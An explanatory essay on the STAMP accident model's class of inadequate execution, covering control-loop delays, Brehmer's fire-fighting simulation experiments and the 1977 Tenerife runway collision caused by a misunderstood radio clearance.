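# When correct safety decisions are not carried out: actuator, communication and time-lag flaws in the STAMP accident model

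## What it means for a correct order not to take effect

STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) explains accidents as failures of control, in which somebody or something was supposed to keep a machine, a plant or an organisation within safe limits and did not. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out the theory in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). She calls one class of these failures inadequate execution. In these cases the decision was right but did no good, because the message was lost or misunderstood, a valve that should have closed stayed open, or the effect came after the damage. Early trials applied the model to a friendly-fire shootdown, a lost satellite and a contaminated town water supply. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies the approach, including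 inadequate execution, to the risk of losing control of AI.

### The control loop

A thermostat controls the heater in an empty house in winter, using a sensor that measures the air temperature. When the reading drops below the setting, the thermostat sends a command down a wire, the heater comes on and the air warms. The sensor detects the rise, and the thermostat switches the heater off at the set temperature.

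In control theory, the thermostat is the controller, which makes the decisions that keep a process within safe limits. A person, an organisation or a program can also be a controller. The thermostat's command to the heater is a control action, as is an instruction, a rule or a setting. The heater is the actuator, which turns a control action into an effect, and the air in the house is the controlled process, which the action is meant to affect. The temperature reading is feedback, information about the state of the process that returns to the controller.

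The control path is everything a control action passes through on its way down, here the wire and the heater. Leveson (2004) called it the "reference channel". The path can be long. In their handbook on STPA, the hazard analysis method built on STAMP, Leveson and Thomas (2018) trace a command to a remotely piloted aircraft from a button on a console, through a computer that encodes it, a network switch, a radio transmitter and a satellite, to a receiver on board. The path can also include software, which now sometimes does the work of the actuator, as Leveson points out in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026).

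*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) lists four things a controller needs: a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and a model of it. The model can be as simple as a thermostat's, which holds only the current temperature and the setting. Inadequate execution occurs when the controller's way of acting on the process fails, though the other three may be sound.

STAMP adds two concepts to the loop to make it a theory of safety. A safety constraint is a limit on behaviour that must hold if people are to avoid a loss. For the empty house, it might be that the air never falls below freezing while there is water in the pipes. A control structure is a hierarchy of controllers, each of which constrains the level below and receives feedback from it. In aviation, air traffic control instructs the flight crew, the crew commands the aircraft's automation, and the automation commands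 the brakes and engines. Leveson and Thomas warn that a downward arrow in a diagram of this hierarchy means only that the designers provided a way to send an order, not that the people or equipment below will obey it.

### Where execution fits in STAMP

STAMP's central claim is that accidents result from inadequate enforcement of safety constraints on a system's development, design and operation. Older methods explain an accident as a chain of events, usually failures, each causing the next. Leveson keeps component failures in the model but also asks why the controls allowed them to happen and do harm.

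The change of view matters most when nothing has failed. Leveson describes a chemical reactor in England in which a computer controlled the flow of both catalyst and cooling water. Its programmers had been told that if any fault occurred, the computer should leave every setting unchanged and sound an alarm. The computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil when the catalyst was already in the reactor and the cooling water had only just begun to increase. It sounded the alarm and left the water at its low rate, and the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the atmosphere. Every component had worked as specified, but the software lacked the constraint that cooling water must flow whenever catalyst does.

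From the basic claim Leveson derives a classification by going round the loop and asking what each part could contribute to an accident. In the 2004 version this gives three classes:

- **Wrong control actions.** The controller issues an unsuitable order or none at all. Perhaps nobody identified the hazard, or the procedure for deciding is bad, or the controller's model of the process is wrong, or several controllers work at cross purposes.
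- **Inadequate execution.** The order is suitable, but something goes wrong between the controller and the effect.
- **Inadequate or missing feedback.** Information about the process is absent, late or false.

The pipes in the empty house can burst because the owner set the thermostat below freezing, because the heater does not light when the thermostat signals it, or because the sensor hangs in sunlight and reads a comfortable temperature when the room is cold.

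Under inadequate execution Leveson lists three entries. A communication flaw means that the order goes missing or changes its meaning on the way. Inadequate actuator operation means that the order arrives and the actuator does nothing, too little, or something else. Time lag means that the right effect comes too late; one part of it is dead time, the interval between issuing a command and the first sign of its effect. Communication flaws and time lags also appear under feedback, since a message can go astray in either direction. The reactor belongs to the first class, because its valves did exactly what the computer's instructions required. (The classification comes from the structure of the loop and not from a count of accidents, so it gives no idea of how common each class is.)

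Inadequate execution is one of the scheme's three classes, but Leveson's 2004 paper gives it only two sentences. One places the fault in the transmission of commands or in the actuator. The other gives an example from design work, in which safety engineers identify the hazards and the constraints that a design must respect but do not communicate them adequately to the designers and testers. Neither sentence mentions time lag, which the diagram lists and Leveson explains in an earlier passage on control loops in general.

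Leveson's 2011 book gives a fuller account. It reduces the possibilities to two, at least one of which must have occurred in any accident. Either the controller did not enforce the safety constraints, or "appropriate control actions were provided but not followed". The book treats feedback problems as one of the reasons why a controller decides badly, rather than as a separate class. Leveson then gives four reasons why a process might not carry out a good command.

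The first reason a correct order may not take effect is a fault in transmission. The second is a fault or failure in the actuator or in a component of the process itself. The third is a missing input, such as power, that execution depends on. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a 2013 aircraft battery incident, in which certain valves should have carried smoke out of the aircraft, but the same battery malfunction had shut down the unit that powered the system operating them. The fourth is an outside disturbance that the controller does not handle. Leveson adds that an actuator may itself be a controller, in which case it can go wrong in all the ways controllers do.

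A correct order can fail to take effect even when nothing breaks. Leveson and Thomas describe a planned test in which a Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. An antenna was between the dummy missile and the target, so the software launched a live missile from a better position instead, as its designers intended. Apparently nobody involved knew that the software could do this.

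### A test for membership

Inadequate execution covers cases in which the order was appropriate when the controller issued it and the safety constraint would have held if the order had taken effect as intended.

The first question rules out cases in which a bad order was carried out correctly. When the Mars Polar Lander's software mistook sensor noise for a touchdown, it wrongly ordered the descent engines to shut down some 40 metres above the surface, and they did. The second question rules out orders that were sensible but could not have been enough. If a pilot lands so far along a short runway that full braking cannot stop the aircraft in time, "brake" is still the right order, but even flawless brakes would not prevent the overrun.

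Leveson and Thomas use an aircraft's wheel brakes as their main worked example. A computer called the brake system control unit should apply the brakes automatically after touchdown if the crew has armed it. The constraint is that the aircraft must begin to slow within a set time and at no less than a set rate.

Suppose the unit sends the brake command on landing, but a wiring error keeps it from reaching the actuator. This is inadequate execution, because the command was appropriate and the aircraft would have slowed if the brakes had come on.

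Now suppose that the unit never sends the command, so the case fails at the first question. During anti-skid braking, the wheel-speed signal may drop to zero for a moment, and the unit may then register the aircraft as stopped. In both cases the aircraft rolls too fast along the runway, but rewiring fixes only the first. The second needs a change in how the unit handles its speed readings.

Other cases from the same example sort as follows.

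| What happens on landing | Right order, given in time? | Class |
|---|---|---|
| The actuator responds slowly and braking is insufficient | Yes | Inadequate execution |
| A pump failure or leak leaves too little hydraulic pressure | Yes | Inadequate execution |
| An attacker blocks the brake command | Yes | Inadequate execution |
| Processing delays inside the unit hold back the command | No, too late | Wrong control action |
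| The unit commands too little braking | No, too weak | Wrong control action |

How a delay is classified therefore depends on when it occurs. If it occurs before the command leaves the controller, the order itself is late, and the 2011 scheme counts late orders among the controller's own faults. A delay after that point is a problem with execution.

Some cases are harder to classify. On a wet runway, the brakes may grip the wheels as the unit commanded while the tyres skim over the water and the aircraft hardly slows. Leveson and Thomas count this as improper execution, and it matches the unhandled disturbance in the 2011 list. One could also argue that a controller that makes no allowance for rain has issued an inadequate order. Careful analysts could disagree, depending on what they think the controller should have been able to handle.

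Or an earlier command may have switched the brakes into an alternate mode that bypasses the unit, so its brake command has no effect. The handbook again treats this as an execution problem, but under the 2004 scheme it could just as easily count as poor coordination between controllers.

In the reverse case, a hydraulic valve fails and the brakes come on during take-off although the unit sent no command. Leveson and Thomas include this among failures of execution, which is reasonable if one treats the decision not to brake as an order that the hardware did not carry out.

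### Accidents that mix classes

Real accidents seldom involve only one class of cause. Leveson wrote in 2011 that "one or more" of the listed causes must be present. In the 2026 paper she goes further, holding that many or all of the factors behind modern losses, from design errors to poor management decisions, usually act together.

Inadequate execution is especially likely to lead to further errors, because controllers tend to assume that their orders worked. Leveson and Thomas describe how a controller issues a command and updates its model of the process as though the command had taken effect. If it had no effect, the controller bases later decisions on a wrong model. The brake unit might withhold a second brake command because it has recorded the first as successful. People also do this, often without noticing, and Leveson and Thomas consider it harder to prevent in people than in software,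 where engineers can check the algorithm for the flaw.

In the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a relief valve stuck open after being signalled to close, and cooling water escaped through it as steam. According to the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, the control room instruments indicated that the valve was closed. The plant had no indicator of the valve's actual position, and the Institution of Chemical Engineers notes that a signal commanding a valve to close is not an adequate substitute for one. Unaware of the leak, the staff used the water level in a vessel called the pressurizer to judge whether water covered the core. The NRC reports that they cut back the flow of emergency cooling water when they saw that it was about to fill the pressurizer.

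All three of the 2004 classes are present in the accident: a command to close the valve that had no effect, false feedback about that effect, and then a wrong order to cut back the water. The membership test applies only to individual orders. The command to close the valve clearly passes and the decision to cut back the water clearly fails, but the test cannot classify the accident as a whole.

Even for a single order, it can be hard to tell whether the order itself was unsafe or was carried out wrongly. In their handbook, Leveson and Thomas report the death of a maintenance worker on a military aircraft. The worker was in the path of the bomb bay door and had set a mechanical interlock to stop it from closing. People in the cockpit then issued a command to close the door. Nothing happened for several hours, until the worker released the interlock and the door closed and killed him. The handbook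 presents this as a case of delayed execution, and the delay certainly contributed. But the worker was already in the door's path when the command was given, so the command was unsafe from the start, and carrying it out promptly would have been no better. The interlock worked as intended, but the command remained active while the door was blocked, and nobody cancelled it.

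## Delay in control loops: what was known before STAMP

The command to close the bomb bay door took effect hours after the crew gave it. Most harmful delays are far shorter, and control engineers had worked out how they cause harm decades before STAMP. Leveson drew on their account of delay and on a 1992 paper about "dynamic decision making" by Berndt Brehmer, a Swedish psychologist who studied how people control things that keep changing while they decide. *Dynamic Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Bjurström and Bakken, 2022) describes Brehmer's paper as an attempt to organise that field around control theory and to study people's decisions in computer simulations. Brehmer regarded delays as inevitable in most complex systems, and the ability to cope with them as central to controlling such systems.

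### Where the time goes

Suppose the thermostat in the empty house signals the heater. The burner takes half a minute to light, a delay called dead time. The air then takes perhaps twenty minutes to warm. Engineers measure this slowness by a time constant, which for a simple process is the time taken to complete about 63 per cent of its response to a sudden change. If the sensor takes a reading only every five minutes, the thermostat can also register the warming up to five minutes late, which is feedback delay.

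Leveson places dead time in the actuator, whereas Brehmer and Elg (2005), in *Heuristics in dynamic decision making*, measure it from the decision to the system's first response, so it includes the time taken to transmit the command. They also use "time constant" loosely, for however long a decision needs to take effect. They point out that all these delays look the same to the person in charge, who sees only that some time passes before a result appears and must know more about the task to tell which delay occurred.

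These delays require a controller to make different predictions. Leveson, following Brehmer, writes that with dead time or a long time constant, the controller must predict when an action will be needed. A thermostat that protects water pipes has to turn on the heater while the air is still above freezing. With feedback delay, the controller must predict when an action has taken effect and when the resources it used will be free again. A fire chief whose crews report late has to judge from the time elapsed whether a fire is out, or risk sending more crews to one that is already out.

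Leveson's classification includes time lag under both execution and feedback. It also includes, among the controller's own faults, a process model that does not account for the lag.

### Why a correct correction does harm when it is late

Take a controller that keeps the water in a tank at a mark by pumping water in or out. For every centimetre of error, it orders the level to move back at *k* centimetres per second. Each order takes *T* seconds to reach the pump. If *x*(*t*) is the error at time *t*, the rate at which the error changes is

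*x*′(*t*) = −*k* · *x*(*t* − *T*)

The level therefore moves at a rate that suited the tank *T* seconds ago.

Suppose the delay is 2 seconds, *k* is 1 per second, and the level stays 10 cm too high until the first order reaches the pump. The water then falls at 10 cm per second and reaches the mark after one second. But orders issued while the level was too high keep arriving for two more seconds, and by then the water is 15 cm too low. The orders to refill also overshoot, and less than four seconds later the level is 21 cm too high. Every order was right for the level when the controller issued it.

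The product *kT* measures how bad this will be. While the error holds steady, *kT* is the correction ordered but not yet felt, divided by the error. In the example *kT* is 2, so the controller has ordered twice the necessary correction before it can see any effect.

The loop is stable, meaning that the swings die away, only if *kT* is below π/2, or about 1.57. At exactly that value, the level can swing for ever by the same amount, with each full cycle lasting 4*T*, so every correction comes a quarter of a cycle late. The pump then works hardest as the water passes the mark, where no correction is needed, and it reduces the error for only half of each cycle and increases it for the rest. With a larger *kT*, the pump adds more to the error than it removes, and the swings grow.

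The loop settles without oscillating only if *kT* is at most 1/e, or about 0.37. (A smooth decay at rate *s* satisfies the equation only if *s*·e^(−*sT*) = *k*, and the left-hand side is at most 1/(e*T*).) With a delay of 2 seconds, *k* must stay below about 0.785 per second for the loop to be stable, and must be no more than about 0.184 per second for the level to settle without oscillating.

| *k* (per second) | *kT* | What the level does, starting 10 cm too high |
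|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Swings to 15 cm too low, then 21 cm too high, and so on, ever wider |
| 0.5 | 1 | Swings to 5 cm too low, then about 2 cm too high, and gradually settles |
| 0.18 | 0.36 | Sinks towards the mark without passing it, and is within 1 cm after about 8 seconds |

The gentlest of these settings, *k* = 0.18, is the quickest to bring the level close to the mark and keep it there, but it is less effective against a continuing disturbance. If rain raises the level by 1 cm per second, the water settles about 5.5 cm too high with *k* at 0.18, compared with 2 cm at 0.5. This is what Leveson means in practice when she says that time lags restrict how fast and how far a controller can reduce the effects of disturbances. Doubling the delay halves both limits on *k*.

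The limits depend only on the total delay, so they are the same whether the 2 seconds pass on the way to the pump or on the way back from the level gauge. An investigator who sees the water level swinging therefore cannot tell from that alone whether the flaw is in execution or in feedback.

### When there is only one chance

The tank gives its controller many attempts. In other cases a single action has to work, and delay turns the matter into a race. Counting from the moment the hazard arises, the action fails if

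*t*(detect) + *t*(decide) + *t*(transmit) + *t*(actuate) > *t*(harm)

Chernobyl's control rods were too slow. Similarly, a stop command does not help if it reaches an AI agent after the damage is done. In TCAS II, a system that warns airline crews of a possible collision, the main actuator is the pilot. Leveson notes that its designers have to allow for the pilot's response time and for how quickly the aircraft can change course.

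NEWFIRE, a computer simulation of forest fires that Brehmer used in experiments, illustrates how delays in a control loop add up. The forest is a grid of squares, and in one version the clock advances in steps of 20 seconds. A fire-fighting unit travels one square per step and needs one more step to get ready on arrival. A spotter plane reports each fire as soon as it starts. Suppose that the fire chief takes 20 seconds to decide, the order reaches the unit at once, and the wind will carry the fire into the next square 100 seconds after it starts. A unit two squares away needs 20 + 40 + 20 = 80 seconds, so it is ready 20 seconds before the fire spreads. A unit five squares away needs 20 + 100 + 20 = 140 seconds, which is 40 seconds too late.

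Even with an instant decision, the distant unit would be 20 seconds late, whereas stationing it three squares closer beforehand would save 60 seconds. A second saved in any term on the left counts the same, so the longest term usually offers the most room for improvement.

When a fire grows too large before a unit reaches it, the cause may be a wrong order rather than a failure of execution. The chief could have known that a unit takes five steps to cross five squares, and could have sent several units to surround the larger fire they would find, so sending only one was a wrong order. If the unit had been close enough but its engine had not started, the order would have been right and the execution at fault.

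### Brehmer's fire chiefs

Experiments with NEWFIRE test how well people allow for such delays. The participant plays a fire chief, who sees a map and clicks on units to send them to squares. The decisions depend on one another because a unit sent to one place is not available elsewhere. The fire also keeps spreading while the chief thinks. Travel, preparation and fire-fighting all take time, which gives the task its time constants. In other experiments, participants also had to cope with dead time and with late reports from the units.

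*Achieving what cannot be done* (Brehmer and Nählinder, 2004) summarises what this work had found by the time STAMP appeared. Participants coped with the time constants and soon learned to respond to a fire fast and with many units. They had considerable trouble with dead time and late reports. Brehmer and Nählinder suggest that this is because people can watch a unit crossing the map but have to infer a dead time or a late report.

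The apparent success with time constants had two possible explanations. The participants might have been matching the number of units to the size the fire would have reached by the time the units arrived, or they might have been sending whatever they had. To find out which, Brehmer and Nählinder gave ten students 28 fires each, on a map of 324 squares with eight units around a base in the middle. A close fire, one or two squares from the nearest unit, required one unit. A distant fire, five or six squares away, required four because it would have spread by the time the units arrived. Each student faced eight fires of each kind, and the other twelve scenarios were there to keep the students from guessing what was coming.

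The students sent an average of 4.2 units to the distant fires, which was nearly the right number, and 3.2 to the close ones, three times as many as needed. They lost one square per close fire, the least possible. At the distant fires they lost 5.7 squares. Correct orders to units waiting at the base would have limited that loss to four, so the students were probably sending about the right number of units to the wrong squares.

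They had also moved almost all of their units out from the base in the 40 seconds before each fire broke out, which the experimenters had not planned for. Brehmer and Nählinder interpret this as a way of avoiding the timing problem, because with units spread across the forest, every fire is near one of them and the chief can treat all fires alike.

A second experiment, with 40 students and 20 scenarios each, prohibited moving units before the fire started. The students now sent the same number of units to close and distant fires during the first time step. That number rose with practice from 1.6 to 2.5, halfway between the one unit and the four units that the two kinds of fire required. The students who lost the least forest sent more units at once, but did not distinguish between the fires any better than the rest. Fire reached the base, which ended the trial, in 84 of 800 scenarios, compared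 with 2 of 280 in the first experiment.

The ban on early movement may not account for all of the large difference in lost bases. The second experiment's clock ran twice as fast, its instructions stressed keeping costs down, and some of its students faced random winds and starting positions. Brehmer and Nählinder also compare the average forest lost by the end of each experiment, which was 2 squares in the first and well over 30 in the second. This comparison is less reliable than it looks because they counted a lost base as the loss of all 324 squares in the second experiment but left such trials out of the averages in the first.

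Brehmer and Elg then tested whether people fall back on habit when they cannot work out the timing. Forty-six students practised on 60 fires and were told after each one whether they had chosen the right number of units. For one group, 80 per cent of the fires needed two units and the rest needed one; for the other group, the proportions were reversed. Both groups then faced 30 new fires without feedback, half needing one unit and half needing two.

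| Practice fires | Sent two units when two were needed | Sent two units when one was needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly two-unit | 92% | 49% |
| Mostly one-unit | 73% | 16% |

Both groups had learned something about the timing, since they sent two units more often when two were needed. Brehmer and Elg attribute the remaining errors to a rule of "better safe than sorry", because an extra unit wastes little but one unit too few means losing control of the fire. This explanation fits the first group well but the second less well, because students in the second group sent too few units to 27 per cent of the fires that needed two, and too many to only 16 per cent of those that needed one. Practice on easy cases seems to have left them underprepared for harder ones.

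The participants were modest numbers of students playing a simulation, and the two later studies varied only the time constants, the kind of delay that people can see. The finding that people cope badly with invisible delays is older. Bjurström and Bakken also list poor handling of long feedback delays among the general results of the early experiments.

### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct way to handle a delay is to predict where the process will be when the order takes effect, and to act on that rather than on where it is now. If the tank's controller subtracted the corrections already on their way before ordering more, it would not drain the tank past the mark. But the prediction depends on the controller's model, and a controller that assumes a delay of 2 seconds when the real one is 4 will make new errors. Leveson points out that a controller may have to infer a delay it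 cannot observe. People find such predictions hard even when they can see the fire on a map. Practice may help. *Training under Imposed Communication Delays Benefits Performance Effectiveness of Distributed Teams* reports that two-person student teams fighting simulated fires, with messages to each other arriving 2 to 6 seconds late, improved on average with practice, though the results depended on the length of the delay and on how the experimenters introduced it.

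A controller can also act without waiting for feedback, and Leveson mentions two ways of doing so. In open-loop control, the controller carries out a planned sequence without checking the results along the way. In feedforward control, it measures a disturbance and responds before it affects the process, as when a heating system senses the outdoor temperature and starts up before the rooms cool. In both cases, the controller does not find out when a command has failed. If a valve fails to close at step three of a planned sequence, the controller will go on to step four with the valve open. Feedforward control is therefore safest when combined with a slower check on the result.

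The students' own remedies were to send more than was needed and to move early. Sending more works if resources are plentiful and the surplus does no harm, as with fire engines but not, say, a drug dose. Moving early shortens the longest delay in the response. Brehmer and Elg note that many American cities do the same by requiring fire stations to be within a set number of minutes of any building. These cities must pay in advance for stations and crews that spend most of their time waiting.

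Leveson notes that organisations often deal with delay by delegating control to lower levels, which get their information sooner. The actions of those levels are also usually closer in time to the accident. Brehmer's later work offers some support for delegation. Bjurström and Bakken report several computerised experiments in which fire-fighters were more efficient when they worked without specific orders. However, the fire-fighters in such a simulation share one aim, and real departments may not. Leveson adds the condition that those at the top must spell out the values lower levels should use to make decisions, and must have an effective way to communicate them. Accident reports have partly attributed several aerospace losses to a poorly managed change from close oversight to this looser kind of control. Delegation shortens one control path, but the people at the end of it now make their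 own decisions, which can be wrong.

Slowing the process increases the other side of the inequality, the time before harm occurs. If a firebreak or damp ground halved the speed of the fire in the worked case, harm would come after 200 seconds instead of 100, and the unit that was 40 seconds late would arrive with 60 seconds to spare. In the tank, if rain flows in more slowly, a gentle and stable correction is enough. Slowing the process requires no prediction and works even when nobody knows the exact delay, but the plant produces less or the train arrives later. The people who accept these losses every day may never see the accident they prevent.

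The delay runs to years for laws and technical standards. Leveson observes that the time needed to develop or change standards may keep them behind current technology and practice. In the same paper, she writes that the time from a basic technical discovery to a commercial product fell from 30 years in the early twentieth century to two to three by 2004, and that the product may be obsolete in five. A standard that takes five years to write could therefore arrive as the product it was meant to govern leaves the market, and rule-making on AI faces the same difficulty. During such delays, Leveson writes, the lower levels of control may have to add to the controls they receive from above or change them to fit the situation.

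## The Tenerife runway collision of 1977: a misunderstood radio clearance

People can also misunderstand an order that arrives on time. On 27 March 1977, at Los Rodeos airport on the Spanish island of Tenerife, a KLM Boeing 747 began its take-off in fog while a Pan American 747 was taxiing towards it on the same runway. The tower had not given KLM permission to take off. About nine seconds after the captain released the brakes, the controller told the crew to wait, but a burst of noise covered the order. The collision killed 583 people and remains the deadliest accident in aviation history.

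Spain led the investigation, and its conclusions appear in the Secretary of Civil Aviation's *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978). The Netherlands, KLM's home country, took part but disagreed with the conclusions, and the Netherlands Aviation Safety Board (1979) published a final report and comments of its own. The US accident investigators could not issue a report because the accident happened under Spanish jurisdiction. The Airline Pilots Forum and Resource's *KLM Pan Am Disaster* recounts that the Air Line Pilots Association therefore worked with human factors specialists on a separate study, *Aircraft Accident Report* (1977). Australian Aviation's *Air Safety, Tragedy at Teneriffe* (1979) reprints most of the Spanish report in English, with times from the KLM cockpit voice recorder to a hundredth of a second.

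### Two aircraft on one runway

The KLM and Pan Am aircraft were both heading for Las Palmas, on a neighbouring island, but were diverted to Tenerife after a bomb exploded in the Las Palmas terminal and a warning of a second one closed the airport. KLM landed at Los Rodeos at 13:38 and Pan Am at 14:15. So many other flights had been diverted there that parked aircraft blocked part of the taxiway. When Las Palmas reopened, the Pan Am crew were ready to leave, but the KLM aircraft was in their way. Two of the Pan Am crew got out to measure the gap and found it too narrow, so they had to wait while KLM took on 55,500 litres of fuel.

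With the taxiway blocked, both aircraft had to taxi along the runway itself to reach the end where they would take off. The tower sent KLM down first and told the crew to turn round at the far end. At 17:02 it told Pan Am to follow, leave the runway by the third exit on the left and report when clear. The safety constraint was that no aircraft could begin take-off while another was on the runway.

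Low cloud was blowing across the airport. The US Federal Aviation Administration's case study *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121* puts runway visibility at 2 to 3 kilometres 17 minutes before the accident and at 300 metres five minutes before it. The controller could see neither aircraft and had to rely on the pilots' radio reports.

The controller correctly ordered the Pan Am crew to leave the runway at the third exit, and this was the first order not carried out. The captain thought he had heard "first" rather than "third", so the copilot asked again, and the controller confirmed the order by counting the exits aloud. The crew identified the first exit at 17:04:26 and the second at 17:05:22, but then taxied past the third. The Spanish investigators thought the crew had either made a mistake or assumed that the controller meant the fourth exit, which was an easier turn. In its comments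 on the Spanish report, the Dutch Department of Civil Aviation pointed to the fog, the small scale of the crew's chart and the checks they were carrying out as they passed the exits.

### "At takeoff"

A departing crew needs two permissions. The route clearance, which the transcripts call the ATC (air traffic control) clearance, gives the course and altitude to fly after take-off. The take-off clearance allows the crew to begin its take-off run, and a crew that has only the route clearance must stay where it is.

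The tower had asked KLM to report when ready for the route clearance. According to the Dutch comments, the crew were busy with their checks and put off copying it down until the aircraft was lined up for departure. They were therefore waiting for the route clearance and the takeoff clearance at the same time.

At 17:05:41 the KLM engines sped up slightly. The copilot told the captain to wait because they had no ATC clearance. The captain said he knew and told the copilot to ask for it. The copilot then radioed that KLM was "ready for takeoff" and waiting for its ATC clearance.

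The Dutch department took this message as a request for both take-off clearance and ATC clearance, while the Spanish investigators held that nobody had asked the controller for take-off clearance. Either reading is possible. A crew that reports itself ready for take-off normally hopes to be told to go, but the ATC clearance was the only thing the copilot said they were waiting for.

The controller replied with the route. KLM was cleared to the Papa radio beacon, and was to climb to flight level 90 (about 9,000 feet) and make a "right turn after takeoff" onto a given heading. The message did not allow the aircraft to move, but it contained the words "cleared" and "takeoff", and it came in reply to a message that had mentioned being ready to go. The captain said "Yes" just before the controller finished speaking, and released the brakes three seconds after the controller finished.

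By then the copilot had begun to read the clearance back, as crews do so that the controller can check it. He repeated the route and added, "We are now at takeoff." The controller, who had not given permission to take off, took this to mean that the KLM aircraft was in position and waiting, but it had been moving for about six seconds.

The controller's interpretation was normal. According to the FAA, when the Spanish, American and Dutch teams first listened to the tower tape together, hardly anyone understood the phrase to mean that KLM was taking off. These professionals missed the meaning even though they knew how the flight had ended, so a controller who expected the aircraft to be stationary could hardly have been expected to catch it. The Pan Am crew also found the phrase unclear, but it worried them enough to speak up.

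### Three seconds of noise

The controller answered "OK", paused for nearly two seconds, and told KLM to stand by for take-off until he called. The Pan Am crew could hear only the end of the "OK". The Pan Am captain said "No", and his copilot radioed that they were still taxiing down the runway. The copilot and the controller were transmitting at the same time.

The times below come from the KLM recorders and are in seconds after 17:06:00. The collision time is derived from the flight data, which the investigators counted back from the impact.

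| Event | Begins | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| KLM copilot reads back the route clearance | 9.6 | 17.8 |
| KLM captain releases the brakes | 11.1 | |
| Tower says "OK" | 18.2 | |
| Squeal in the KLM cockpit | 19.4 | 22.1 |
| Tower tells KLM to stand by | 20.1 | 21.8 |
| Pan Am's call sign | 21.9 | 23.4 |
| Tower asks Pan Am to report the runway clear | 25.5 | 28.9 |
| Pan Am agrees to do so | 29.6 | 30.7 |
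| KLM flight engineer first asks about Pan Am | 32.4 | |
| Captain gives his answer | 35.7 | |
| Collision | 49.0 | |

The squeal comes from two stations transmitting at once. Each station sends out a steady wave, the carrier, and the speaker's voice varies its strength. A receiver turns these variations back into sound. When it picks up two carriers, they drift in and out of step because no two transmitters run at exactly the same frequency. The strength of their sum therefore rises and falls |*f*₁ − *f*₂| times a second, where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the two frequencies, and the receiver plays this as a tone. On the approach frequency at Los Rodeos, 119.7 megahertz, a mismatch of only one part in 100,000 would produce a tone of about 1,200 hertz, which is within the range of speech.

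When two people transmit at once, neither can hear the other, because a radio of this kind does not receive while it is transmitting. The controller therefore missed most of what Pan Am said, and the Pan Am crew missed his order to KLM. Both had reason to think their own messages had gone through.

The KLM crew were the only ones in a position to hear both messages, but they heard a squeal instead. It began more than a second after the "OK" and covered the whole order to stand by. It obscured Pan Am's warning just as badly. The timed transcript from the KLM recorder lists only the warning's final call sign, which began about a tenth of a second after the controller stopped talking. The same few seconds of noise thus disrupted both a control action sent down to KLM and feedback sent up to the tower.

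How much the crew could make out is uncertain. The Spanish investigators wrote that the order was less clear than it should have been but still intelligible. That is a judgement about a recording, which an investigator can replay, whereas the crew heard it once, during a take-off. (The investigators' own figures for the length of the noise also vary: the times in the transcript give 2.7 seconds, and another passage gives 3.74.)

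Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation called the tower's "OK" incorrect "although irrelevant", because the take-off had begun about six and a half seconds earlier. The word therefore cannot have caused the captain to start, but it may well have helped keep him going, since it was the only part of the reply to reach the cockpit before the noise, and it sounded like agreement. It also prompted the Pan Am crew to transmit, and their transmission masked the order to wait.

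### Hearing what one expects

The ambiguous wording and the noise led to a collision because the listeners interpreted unclear words according to what they expected to hear. The controller expected a waiting aircraft and heard a report of one, while the captain, it seems, expected permission to take off and took the clearance as that permission. The wording and the noise do not fully explain the captain's decision on their own. Most crews presumably understood the word "takeoff" in a route clearance, though it could be misunderstood, and a crew that knows it has missed something because of noise can ask for a repeat.

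The Spanish investigators suggested several reasons for the captain's expectation. He had been an instructor for more than ten years, and in a simulator the instructor usually plays the controller and gives the take-off clearance himself. Many simulated flights have no radio exchange, so the pilots take off without any clearance. He was also short of time. A Dutch law of December 1976 had taken away captains' discretion to extend their crews' working hours and made them liable to prosecution for exceeding the limit. Calculating the limit had become so complicated that he had radioed Amsterdam for help, and was told that there would probably be no problem if he left before a certain time. The weather might also have closed the runway before he could leave.

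The captain's simulator habit is a more useful explanation than his hurry because it accounts for the particular mistake he made. After years in simulators, where nobody withholds a take-off clearance, he could easily have overlooked that he lacked one, whereas hurry could have led to many other mistakes. This explanation remains an inference, since nobody in the KLM cockpit survived to say what the captain had understood.

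Expectation also affected what happened next. When the noise stopped, the tower asked Pan Am to report the runway clear, and Pan Am agreed. Both messages were audible in the KLM cockpit and implied that Pan Am was still on the runway. The first may have been easier to ignore because the controller called the plane "Papa Alpha" instead of its usual name, "Clipper", which the controller had used less than two minutes before.

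The flight engineer asked whether Pan Am was not clear of the runway, and repeated the question when the captain did not catch it. The captain answered with an emphatic "Oh, yes". Nobody said any more about it, and the aircraft collided about 13 seconds later.

An Air Line Pilots Association study group, quoted in the Vietnamese-language encyclopedia article *Thảm họa sân bay Tenerife*, writes that both pilots, unlike the flight engineer, faced heavy demands on their attention as the visibility worsened. This would explain why the flight engineer picked up a message that the pilots let pass, but not why he gave way.

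The Spanish investigators thought the captain's prestige made it hard for his crew to imagine him making so large an error. He was KLM's chief flying instructor and had himself certified the copilot, who had only 95 hours on the 747. The Dutch department replied that such differences in rank are normal in a cockpit, and that the copilot had shown he was willing to correct the captain by doing so when the engines sped up. That is fair, but a copilot who has corrected his captain once may find it harder to do so again half a minute later, with the aircraft already moving.

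### What Spain and the Netherlands disagreed about

The Dutch comments accept the facts and the evidence in the Spanish report. The quarrel is over which facts explain the others.

The report by Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation identified four actions by the KLM captain as the "fundamental cause": he took off without clearance, did not obey the order to stand by, did not stop when Pan Am reported that it was still on the runway, and assured the flight engineer that Pan Am had left it. The report listed the simultaneous transmissions and inadequate language as contributing factors.

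The Dutch department treated the misunderstanding as the main cause, arguing that the captain took off because the radio exchange had convinced him that he had permission. Aviation Safety Network, an online accident database, gives a matching probable cause: the KLM crew took off without clearance but "in the absolute conviction" that they had it, through a misunderstanding that arose from both sides' use of "usual terminology".

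The department also disputed the Spanish account of a captain under strain. It argued that the voices on the recorder were calm and that the early increase in engine power was a routine check. When the Pan Am crew first saw the KLM lights, 9.5 seconds before the impact, the aircraft were 700 metres apart, so visibility was well above the 300 metres that KLM required for take-off. The captain had also waited for the route clearance after the copilot reminded him that they did not have it.

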